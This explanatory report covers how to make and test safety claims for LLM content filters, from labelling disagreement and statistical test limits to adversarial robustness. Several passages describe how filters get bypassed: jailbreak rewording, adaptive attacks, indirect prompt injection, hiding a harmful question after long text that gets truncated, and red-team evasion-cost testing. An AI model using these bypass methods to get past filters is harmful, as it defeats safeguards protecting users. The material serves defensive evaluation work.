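Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which produces a single label in all three situations and hides which one occurred. The stage 2 documents should therefore include the policy version, the rule for settling disagreements and what labellers judge, such as the prompt alone or the whole interaction. In an audit of 1,050 pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, labels for the prompt alone matched labels for the whole interaction only 62.8% of the time.

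### How disagreement limits the accuracy a developer can claim

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for safety filters. The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of prompts. Of all the prompts, 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% went from harmful to safe.

A filter that reproduced the students' labels perfectly would be only 72.5% accurate against the original labels. If half of the prompts had originally been harmful, its apparent miss rate would be 12.3/50, or about 25%, and it could improve that figure only by disagreeing with the students. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that other classifiers found difficult, so disagreement over ordinary traffic should be much lower. But a filter is also likely to make its errors on difficult prompts,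 and that is where a developer most needs reliable labels.

A general limit follows from the same reasoning. Suppose two labellers disagree on a share d of the items. On each disputed item the filter can agree with at most one of them, so

average accuracy against the two labellers ≤ 1 − d/2.

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people each judged whether to allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and initially agreed on 85.5%. Because they disagreed on the other 14.5%, a filter's average agreement with the two could be at most about 92.8%. A filter that matched one person 97% of the time could match the other at most 88.5% of the time. A developer can report higher accuracy after a third person settles the disagreements, but the claim then depends on that person's decisions.

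Disagreement between experts can change a filter's miss rate more than the overall disagreement rate suggests. Suppose expert A labels 2,000 requests as harmful and 2,000 as harmless. The filter misses 80 of the harmful requests (4%) and blocks 10 of the harmless ones. Expert B considers 200 of A's harmful requests harmless and 100 of A's harmless requests harmful, so B counts 1,900 harmful requests in total. The experts disagree on 7.5% of the requests, about half the rate in *Guarding with Judgment*.

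| Labels | Misses | Harmful requests | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80 | 2,000 | 4.0% |
| Expert B, best case for the filter | 90 | 1,900 | 4.7% |
| Expert B, worst case for the filter | 180 | 1,900 | 9.5% |

In the best case, B considers all 80 of the missed requests harmless, and all 10 of the wrongly blocked ones are among the 100 that B considers harmful, but the filter still let the other 90 through. In the worst case, B agrees that all 80 were harmful, and the filter also passed all 100. A claim of "at most 5%" is true by A's labels but may be badly wrong by B's. Testing more requests of the same kind would not close this gap.

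Astroware AI tried to correct for bad labels by reviewing 1,420 of its filter's apparent errors against its own policy. It judged 77% of the apparent misses to be labelling mistakes. One benchmark, for example, had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The correction reduced the smaller version's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Many of these corrections look sensible, and a customer who adopts the company's policy may find 3.1% the more relevant figure. But reviewing only the filter's errors can lower the miss rate but never raise it. If a benchmark labels a harmful prompt safe and the filter lets it through, the label and the filter agree, so no one reviews the prompt. The company calls its corrected figures conservative because it did not review every error, but that doesn't remove the bias. In a fairer check, reviewers would relabel a random sample of all the prompts without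 seeing the filter's decisions.

### Data, training, verification and deployment

Stage 3 covers the data. The developer writes and justifies requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, logs how the team produced the data, and records checks on the result. The team needs separate datasets for development, internal tests and final verification.

HaloGuard's training data show how accuracy and balance can fail. The company translated English examples into other languages and used a language model to check that harmful requests had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks found accurate, so the company switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. That may have been the best option, but a safety case would have to record the weaker evidence for those languages. Harmful examples also made up only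 28.7% of the Indic-language data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. In a multilingual test, the smaller filter blocked 68.5% of harmless Indic-language prompts, which the company attributes to thin coverage.

In stage 4 the developer trains the model and logs each important decision, including the choice of base model and threshold, with the reasons for it. Results on the internal test set help the developer choose between candidates. In stage 5 the developer must provide results on verification data that were not used in development, and justify those data. The data should include realistic cases that are likely to be hard for the model.

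Developers often fail to keep these two stages separate. Astroware AI ran PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, at every major training iteration of HaloGuard and adjusted the training data in response, though it describes the benchmark as an out-of-distribution test. In AMLAS terms, this makes the benchmark an internal test set, so a safety case would need fresh data for stage 5.

Automated labelling is another weak point in verification. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated judges and found pairwise agreement of 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer who uses one such judge to label verification data should compare a sample of its labels with those of human experts.

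Stage 6 puts the model into the real system. Its documents include an integration test plan, the test results, and a log of assumptions about hardware, software and expected inputs. The developer also has to arrange for someone to notice when an assumption no longer holds. A common failure is that the deployed system differs from the tested one. HaloGuard, for instance, was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, so an operator needs extra software to handle longer requests. If that software cuts off the end of a request, a user can hide a harmful question after a long harmless text. The company recommends checking overlapping sections of the text instead.

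The team may also have to return to stage 1 after deployment. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had not foreseen this hazard and had to revise its analysis.

### AMLAS outside its authors' group

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang applied part of AMLAS to an open-source self-driving system. They chose the component that predicts where other road users will go, listed its five functions, put the word "wrongly" in front of each to find possible malfunctions, and derived four safety goals. A filter's developer could start the same way, with "wrongly passes a request" and "wrongly blocks a request".

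Because the component already existed, Odu and colleagues followed an adaptation of AMLAS for finished systems. This adaptation uses only stages 1, 2 and 6. They produced 16 artefacts from public code and papers. They had no live driving or simulation data to analyse the effect of later changes, and they describe the result as a static safety case.

A company that buys a filter is in much the same position. It can define the scope, write the requirements and test the filter in its own service, but only the supplier has the data and training records. The company should probably collect its own verification data.

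The requirements are difficult even with full access. According to Paterson and colleagues, the SMIRK team stressed the importance of context and safety requirements, and of repeating the stages as problems emerge. Paterson and colleagues list two relevant open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### A usable form for a claim

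A developer can collect the decisions from all six stages in one sentence:

*For items in domain D, under configuration C, the miss rate against policy P is at most p, with confidence 1 − α, until condition E.*

The domain D covers the users, languages and tasks, and whether an item is a request, a response or a whole conversation. The configuration C includes the filter's version, its threshold and the software around it. The report on HaloGuard's larger version gives a miss rate of 7.7% and a false-block rate of 4.7% in one place, and 9.6% and 3.5% in another. Different thresholds in C could explain the two pairs, but a customer would need to know which pair applies to the product.

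P is a particular version of the policy and the rule for settling disputed labels. The confidence 1 − α accounts for chance in the choice of test items and depends on their number, but it does not cover wrong labels or changes in traffic. E is the condition under which the claim expires, such as retraining the filter or changing the policy. A developer should add a second claim about the false-block rate, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

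Claims about a filter also differ in strength. It helps to separate four levels, each with all the requirements of the previous one and more.

| Strength | Example | Additional support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The filter missed 80 of 2,000 harmful requests in the March test | Accurate records |
| Evaluation result | For requests like those sampled, the miss rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence | A random sample, separate from development, with sound labels |
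| Generalisation to deployment | In live English traffic, the miss rate will be at most 5% for the next six months | Reasons to expect live requests to resemble the test, and a way to notice if they stop doing so |
| Impossibility | No harmful English request can get past the filter | A proof that covers every such request |

The usable form fits the second level if D describes the tested requests, and the third if D describes the live traffic. An impossibility claim has no p, and a single miss refutes it. Product descriptions often report an observation in words that customers will read as a generalisation.

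Three typical product statements can be rewritten as follows, with invented figures.

Assurance-case methods replace a claim such as "the filter blocks 96% of harmful requests" with one that can be tested. A testable version would be that, with 95% confidence, version 3 of the filter at threshold 0.7 misses at most 5% of the single English requests to the chat service that version 4 of the policy defines as harmful. This claim expires after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the filter, threshold or policy. The filter missed 4% in the one test behind the original claim, and the 5% limit leaves some room for chance.

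The developer replaces "Protects users in 46 languages" with a separate claim for every language with enough expert labels, and makes no claim for the others. The Hindi claim is that, for single requests, the same version and threshold have a miss rate of at most 8% and a false-block rate of at most 3% against the same policy, with 95% confidence for each, until the same changes occur. HaloGuard's training data cover 46 languages, but its results for Indic languages show that this coverage is weak evidence of how well a filter protects users in each language.

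A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. A testable version of "continuously hardened against jailbreaks" is that, when testers reword harmful English requests up to 20 times each with the methods in a named test plan, at least one version gets past the same filter for at most 30% of requests, judged by the same policy, with 95% confidence. This claim holds only until someone discovers a new method or changes the filter. Each request is counted once with all its rewordings, so the figure is much higher than the ordinary miss rate. Astroware AI makes a similar statement about hardening, and acknowledges that it must run its tests for longer to turn robustness "from a claim into a measured trend".

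### Doubts, wider arguments and templates

Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby began to set out in 2020, limits arguments to a few kinds of step between claims and requires a justification for each step. Replacing "the filter is effective" with "the miss rate is at most 5%" is one kind of step. Applying a test result to live traffic is another, and usually has the weaker justification.

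Developers using Assurance 2.0 also search for defeaters and keep them in the case with the responses. They can stop when no remaining credible doubt would change the decision, and they record any smaller doubts they accept. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to guardrails in GSN. In its natural-language example, filters look for unusual text and paraphrase suspicious requests, while counter-claims in the diagram represent attacks that may still work. The developer updates the case as new attacks appear. The example illustrates the method and gives no error rates for a real product.

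Assurance 2.0 also separates confidence in a whole claim from the confidence level of a statistical result. Suppose that applying a test result to live use depends on the test sample, the labels, the similarity of live traffic to the test data and the software around the filter. If the developer is 95% sure of each, the combined doubt could be as high as 20%. The total is rough because the individual numbers are mostly judgements, but it shows why 95% confidence in a test result shouldn't be treated as 95% confidence that the filter will work.

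The BIG argument places this work in a larger safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the argument weighs safety against other values, treats technical and social questions together, and ties both to established safety practice. Habli and colleagues divide the case into arguments about ethics, the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose and general-purpose models. AMLAS supports the third, while guardrails for general-purpose models come under the fourth. A filter built on a language model falls partly under both, so its developer may need evidence about the base model as well as the filter. The ethics argument would also have to cover who is harmed by false blocks. A filter could meet its target for misses and still be unacceptable if it rejected two-thirds of harmless requests in some languages.

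The reusable templates that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 classify claims, arguments and evidence. They also include patterns for problems that older safety cases seldom faced, such as models that a supplier updates without notice. An operator who rents a filter could use the pattern for such updates to decide which tests to repeat after one. The categories overlap by design, and choosing the right category does not establish that the evidence is sufficient.

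One assurance-case pattern, designed for cases without a reliable "ground truth", is especially relevant to filters. It compares a new system with an existing one rather than with a perfect standard. This can work even when labels are poor. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, for example, the automated judges often disagreed about individual answers but showed broadly similar trends across large samples. A developer might therefore have good evidence that a new filter misses less than the old one without knowing either miss rate precisely. The comparison supports a claim of acceptable safety only if the old filter was acceptable for the same use.

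## Test coverage and statistical limits on error rates

The claim that a filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests, with 95% confidence, depends on which requests the testers chose and how many they ran. Testers need to run enough requests to support the figure, however well they choose them, and even a large test can leave out a whole language.

### What coverage means for a filter

In ordinary software testing, coverage usually means code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning because a line that never ran may contain a fault. Code coverage means very little for a learned filter because the same code processes every request. One harmless question in English can give nearly full coverage, while the errors lie in the learned parameters.

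*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one test input activates. High coverage proved too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost all of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual inputs can still cause errors after coverage reaches 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link between coverage measures like this one and a network's robustness. Each neuron takes part in many decisions, and a test that activates it once checks very few of them.

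ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives a more general reason. Testers of ordinary software can work from the structure of the problem or of the program, which partly match. In most systems that learn from data, the two structures don't match, so testing every part of the model does not test every part of the problem.

Test coverage for a filter has to be measured over the hazards and policy clauses it must handle, and over the languages, formats and conversation lengths in which requests arrive. Suppose a chat service has ten policy clauses, five languages, four formats and three ranges of conversation length, which makes 600 combinations. As few as 50 well-chosen requests can include every pair of values, such as malware with Swahili or Swahili with pasted code. This technique, called combinatorial testing, finds gaps with few tests, but one request per pair is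 far too few to estimate a miss rate.

### Four criteria for the test data

TR 5469 sets out four criteria for test data, all based on a prior analysis of the system's hazards. The right-hand column applies them to the chat service, with invented findings.

| Criterion | Chat service |
|---|---|
| Every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data | The analysis includes harmful requests that users split across several messages. The test set has none, so the testers write some. |
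| The data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk | Users ask for malware in plain questions and by pasting code. All the pasted code in the test set is Python, so the testers add other programming languages. |
| The data for each situation are large and diverse enough | The developer wants to claim a miss rate of at most 5% for malware requests in Swahili but has only 20 examples. Even with no misses, it needs 59, preferably from many writers. |
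| Results are stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant | The testers add spelling mistakes and change names in 500 requests that the filter blocked. It lets 30 of the altered requests through, so the developer has to find out why. |

The third criterion, "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training", is the hardest to meet because no finite set of requests can provide that coverage for a filter that accepts any text. TR 5469 also suggests deriving the amount of data partly from the intended reduction in risk, which a developer can do.

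### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a filter misses a share p of harmful requests and testers pick n of them at random. The chance that the filter blocks all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 tests and no misses, the limit is 0.0998%, which supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. If the true miss rate were higher than the limit, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 tests would be less than 5%.

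| Claimed miss rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 |
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 |
| At most 0.01% | 29,956 |
| At most one in 420,000 | about 1.26 million |

The last row shows the miss rate the chat service's filter would need to stay below the failure-rate ceiling for SIL 1. The service would take more than 34 years to receive that many harmful requests.

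When the filter misses at least one request, the upper limit is the miss rate p at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many misses or fewer. In 3,000 tests, one miss raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer needs about 4,740 tests in total with no further misses. In the earlier example, the filter missed 80 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 4%. The upper limit is 4.8%, so the test supports the claim "at most 5%". The same claim would hold with 83 misses, but not with 84.

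These limits apply to one filter and one claim. After retraining the filter on its misses, the developer needs fresh test requests. Making many claims also raises the chance that at least one is false. With 46 languages and 95% confidence in each, about two claims could be false by chance. To be 95% confident in all 46 together, the developer needs 134 clean tests per language for a 5% limit, compared with 59 for a single language.

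### Averages that hide a weak language

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 test requests were in English and 100 in Swahili, and the filter missed 57 of the English requests and 23 of the Swahili ones. The overall miss rate is still 4%, with the same limit of 4.8%, but the rate is 3% for English and 23% for Swahili. With only 100 Swahili tests, the true miss rate for Swahili could be as high as 31%. If half of the harmful requests in live use were in Swahili, the overall miss rate would be about 13%.

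Real filters show similar gaps. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested several filters on 100 simple harmful requests in each of six languages. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. These appear to be F1 scores, since each converts to a whole number of blocked requests. If so, the filter missed 16% of all requests (98 of 600), but 2% in English and 39% in Bengali. A larger version missed only 9% in Bengali, so most of those requests could be classified correctly. The samples are small, so two misses in 100 are compatible with a true English miss rate of about 6%.

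Averaging across filters can hide as much variation as averaging across languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Across five small general-purpose models used as filters, the share of harmful cases caught fell by only 0.9 percentage points in Swahili and Amharic, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.8. One model accounted for most of this, with a fall of 5.5 points, while two others blocked more. For one filter, about 11% of decisions flipped in each of the two languages. The study added Swahili and Amharic after registering its plan. Amharic was also the only language in a non-Latin script, so the results can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar script from that of scarce training data.

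A filter's scores can depend even on the language of the policy. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests in which filters often gave different scores when the same policy was in Farsi rather than English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest when everything was in English, and calls such results a "deceptive ceiling". A developer making a claim about Swahili therefore needs Swahili tests, with the policy in the language the deployed filter will use.

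### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula for clean tests assumes that the tests are independent, the requests come from the claim's domain, and the labels are correct.

Near-duplicates are the most common threat to independence. Suppose testers write 100 harmful requests, have a language model reword each one into 30 versions, and run all 3,000 without a miss. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the testers have really run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%, not 0.1%. If the results for different versions are only partly alike, with correlation ρ, a standard adjustment from survey statistics gives

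effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of versions per request. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 194, and the limit is about 1.5%. The testers can't estimate ρ from a run without misses, so the cautious choice is to count original requests only.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that additional tests without failures can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the software. A long run without failures can mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests are so alike that one success makes the next almost certain. Confidence can fall when the assessor takes the second possibility seriously.

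The second assumption is that the test requests resemble those in use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Testers who follow the criteria in TR 5469 deliberately include many rare cases, so their raw miss rate will not match the rate in live traffic. They can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how common each kind of request is in use. The chat service's operator would have to estimate these frequencies from live traffic, where it sees mainly the requests that the filter blocked. Users who keep trying to defeat the filter are a separate problem that calls for adversarial tests.

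Wrong labels can invalidate a perfect test result. Suppose experts label 3,061 harmful requests but mistake 61 of them for harmless ones. The filter, trained on the same experts' labels, lets those 61 through and blocks the other 3,000. The test therefore records 3,000 harmful requests and no misses. The true miss rate is 2%, which is 20 times the calculated limit of 0.1%. More tests labeled by the same experts would lower the limit without changing the true rate.

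### Filters on data they have not seen

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, violates the first two assumptions. The filter may have memorised the answers. A developer who builds a filter on another company's language model can seldom rule out contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some language models, before any further training, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

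*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters from seven organisations and observed a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts may also have been harder, and this kind of comparison can't rule that out.

A filter can also do badly on new data without having memorised anything. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 ordinary and malicious prompts. The usual test draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared it with a stricter test that trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. For probes on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly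 chosen ordinary one) fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one.

The loss varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Many datasets contain only malicious prompts or only ordinary ones, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts explain the whole loss. None of seven standard remedies came close to removing the loss.

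The same study tested existing filters by category. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system will read, such as an email. Meta designed Llama Guard mainly for harmful content in conversations, so the low figures are unsurprising, but a safety case can't use the 97.4% figure for any other category.

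A gap between benchmark scores can also come from a difference in task rather than contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 examples from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests, and the detector is meant to find prompt injections. In Fomin's tests, what appears to be the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests. Much of the drop probably comes from testing the detector on a task it wasn't trained to do.

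A developer can reduce all of these problems by commissioning new requests after training ends, from people who have not seen the training data, and removing any requests that closely match that data. Leaving out whole datasets is a cheaper check, but it may still make the filter look better than it is if the remaining datasets use similar methods.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

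The number of tests needed to support a claimed failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for aircraft software that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy on test, the expected time until the first failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years.

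Fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli applied this method to one experimental program and calculated that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer one. After 40 failures in their data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 it was 70 times. A developer who retrains a filter on its misses will probably see the same pattern, since common phrasings turn up before rare ones. Retraining can also introduce new errors.

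Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A filter qualifies because the chat service receives 100 harmful requests a day, but the filter could score 1.26 million in 35 hours at ten requests a second. Obtaining 1.26 million different harmful requests with reliable labels is the difficult part. At two minutes each, labelling alone would take 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one expert's working time.

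Two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right, had become more important. The limit on what tests can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they denied having set a universal number, though others had assumed they had. For a filter where experts disagree on 7.5% of the labels, the limit may be an error rate closer to 1% than to one in a million.

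### What prior knowledge can add

The calculations so far use test results alone. The same arithmetic would require driverless cars to cover impossible distances to show that accidents were rare enough. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) replied in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such analyses ignore what engineers know beforehand. A Bayesian calculation includes this knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test.

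Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which requires a judgement about how likely every possible error rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, which has roots in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those consistent with these probabilities.

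Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any tests, that a filter's miss rate is at most a = 0.01%, and wants to claim that it is at most b = 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ at exactly 0.01% and the rest just above 0.1%. After n clean tests,

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 3,270 clean tests to reach 95%. One who starts at 90% needs about 830, and one who starts at 10% needs about 5,710. An assessor who has good prior evidence can therefore do much less testing.

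A single miss reduces confidence in the claim to zero, because the least favourable prior can put the probability θ on a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss has ruled out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the assessor can avoid this by also having evidence that the software is not perfect. It is easy to accept that a learned filter is imperfect, but hard to show beforehand that it is very reliable.

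Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. Their target was a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. An assessor who keeps only a few of the probabilities in that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 in total if one fails.

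Whether this helps a filter's developer depends on where the prior comes from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes test results more important. Those methods could also have justified a strong prior. An earlier filter's record could substitute for them, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. After retraining, the developer has to argue that the new filter is no worse than the old one before relying on the old one's results.

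### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

The methods above judge a filter whose threshold is already fixed. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target ε. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a version for missed detections. The developer scores n harmful requests that the filter has not seen before, called the calibration set, and picks the highest threshold for which

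(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 harmful requests and a target miss rate of 5%, the filter may miss at most 49. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful request as a miss, which is the worst case. The method works however poor the filter's scores are, but a 5% target requires at least 19 harmful requests.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 49 misses in 1,000, nearly half of those sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. A stricter version, which Schirmer and colleagues also describe, holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, so it fits a claim with a stated confidence level. For 95% confidence, an exact binomial limit allows at most 38 misses in 1,000.

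Neither version makes a weak filter useful, because a low enough threshold can meet almost any target by blocking nearly everything. Schirmer and colleagues tested whether they could limit missed detections on mathematical solutions, where the monitor had to catch wrong answers. The miss rate stayed within the target, but the false-alarm rate was high when the target was strict. In separate tests on harmful conversations, they limited false alarms instead. A monitor using Llama Guard's scores caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations in one dataset, while a model trained for the other dataset caught nearly all of the unsafe conversations in that dataset.

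The strength of such a guarantee depends on what the percentage refers to. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, limits harmful actions that are carried out to a set share of all actions, for example 1%. In the chat service, only 0.01% of requests are harmful, so a filter that blocked nothing would satisfy a 1% limit.

The method's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration requests and the next request are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is weaker than independence, and *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, assumes only exchangeability for its basic theorem. The assumption still fails if next month's harmful requests differ systematically from those in the calibration set, or if a blocked user rewords a request until one version passes, because the later versions depend on the filter's earlier decisions.

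Even when exchangeability holds, the filter can meet a 5% target overall while missing 23% of Swahili requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with a similar problem in AI agents by setting a separate threshold and target for each type of data that an agent passes to its tools, and combining types that can't be certified on their own. A developer could do the same for languages. With 100 Swahili calibration requests and a 5% target, the filter may miss at most four of them, so it would need a much lower threshold for Swahili and would block more harmless requests in that language.

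## Evidence of robustness against deliberate misuse

The error rates so far describe harmful requests that resemble the ones in a test. People who try to defeat a filter choose what to send, learn from each refusal and can share whatever works, so they don't send a random sample of such requests.

If each new wording of a harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the hypothetical filter, a user who tried 14 wordings would have about an even chance of success, and one who tried 45 would have a 90% chance. Someone who learns from the refusals should need fewer attempts, and anyone who hears of a successful wording can use it until the developer fixes the filter. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally do better than fixed test sets suggest. In *FORK* (2026), attacks on an AI agent protected by a filter succeeded 5.3% of the time on a fixed test, but 54.6% of the time on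 a different test where the attacker could adapt to feedback.

Running more sampled requests would not help, since the sample is the problem. In the safety case, the developer has to claim that defeating the filter takes a certain kind of person at least a certain amount of effort, instead of claiming that the miss rate is at most 5%. Burglar-resistant safes are rated in much the same way, by how many minutes they withstand skilled people with specified tools.

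### Claims about effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure effort with a "safeguard evasion cost" curve. Each tester receives a set of harmful requests, and the curve shows how many of them the tester has got answered after each hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates from them. A claim based on such curves could take this form:

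*A person of kind K, with resources R, needs at least H hours to get useful answers to r of the requests in set Q from system S, until condition E.*

K might be a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. R covers money, software and published bypasses (methods of getting harmful answers despite the safeguards). S has to include the filter, the guarded model and the other safeguards, because testers normally attack them together.

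The number r matters because some kinds of harm require a lot of help. Someone who needs dozens of correct answers to make a weapon gains little from a bypass that works on only one question. A universal bypass, which works on nearly every harmful question in a subject, is much more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case of this kind is difficult to justify where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. Estimating the risk requires a sound figure for H and also an estimate of how many people would spend that long.

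It is hard to choose H from the test results. Suppose six testers each spend up to 100 hours trying to get ten malware requests answered. One gets all ten answered after 60 hours, another gets two answered after 90, and the other four get none. Averaging the results would obscure the first tester's success, so the developer might claim 60 hours. But that is the fastest time among only six people, and if 6,000 people with similar skills tried, some would probably be faster.

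### Stating the requirement and describing the safeguards

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, recommends a five-step process in which developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, document evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

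A developer can derive the requirement from a usage policy. For example, a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Read literally, this means that no user could ever carry out such an attack with the model. The institute recommends making the requirement testable by specifying whom the safeguards must stop and under what assumptions. For the chat service, the requirement might be that a person with no programming experience, $1,000 and a month to spare cannot obtain working malware. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) similarly urges researchers to test clear product safety specifications against what real attackers might do before they test abstract ethical principles.

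The institute divides safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep dangerous users from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective over time. A test result applies to the safeguards described as being tested, so if a developer tests a filter together with identity checks and account bans, the hours apply to the combination, not to the filter alone.

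Bans also interfere with testing, because testers who keep losing accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue after a ban while adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The developer can then say how much of the total effort comes from the filter and how much from the bans.

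### Choosing the testers

The strength of evidence about how much effort it takes to evade a filter depends on who the testers are. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and adding an open competition to bring in a wider range of approaches. The testers should be more competent on average than the people the claim covers. A test with novices could support a claim about novices, but only weakly, since the developer would have to show that the testers were as determined as novices who would actually attempt misuse.

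Testers need enough time, in some cases months, because real attackers can keep trying after a testing contract ends. Testers also need at least as much information as attackers will have. If the developer plans to publish a description of the filter, testers should get it too, along with internet access, other AI models and a budget.

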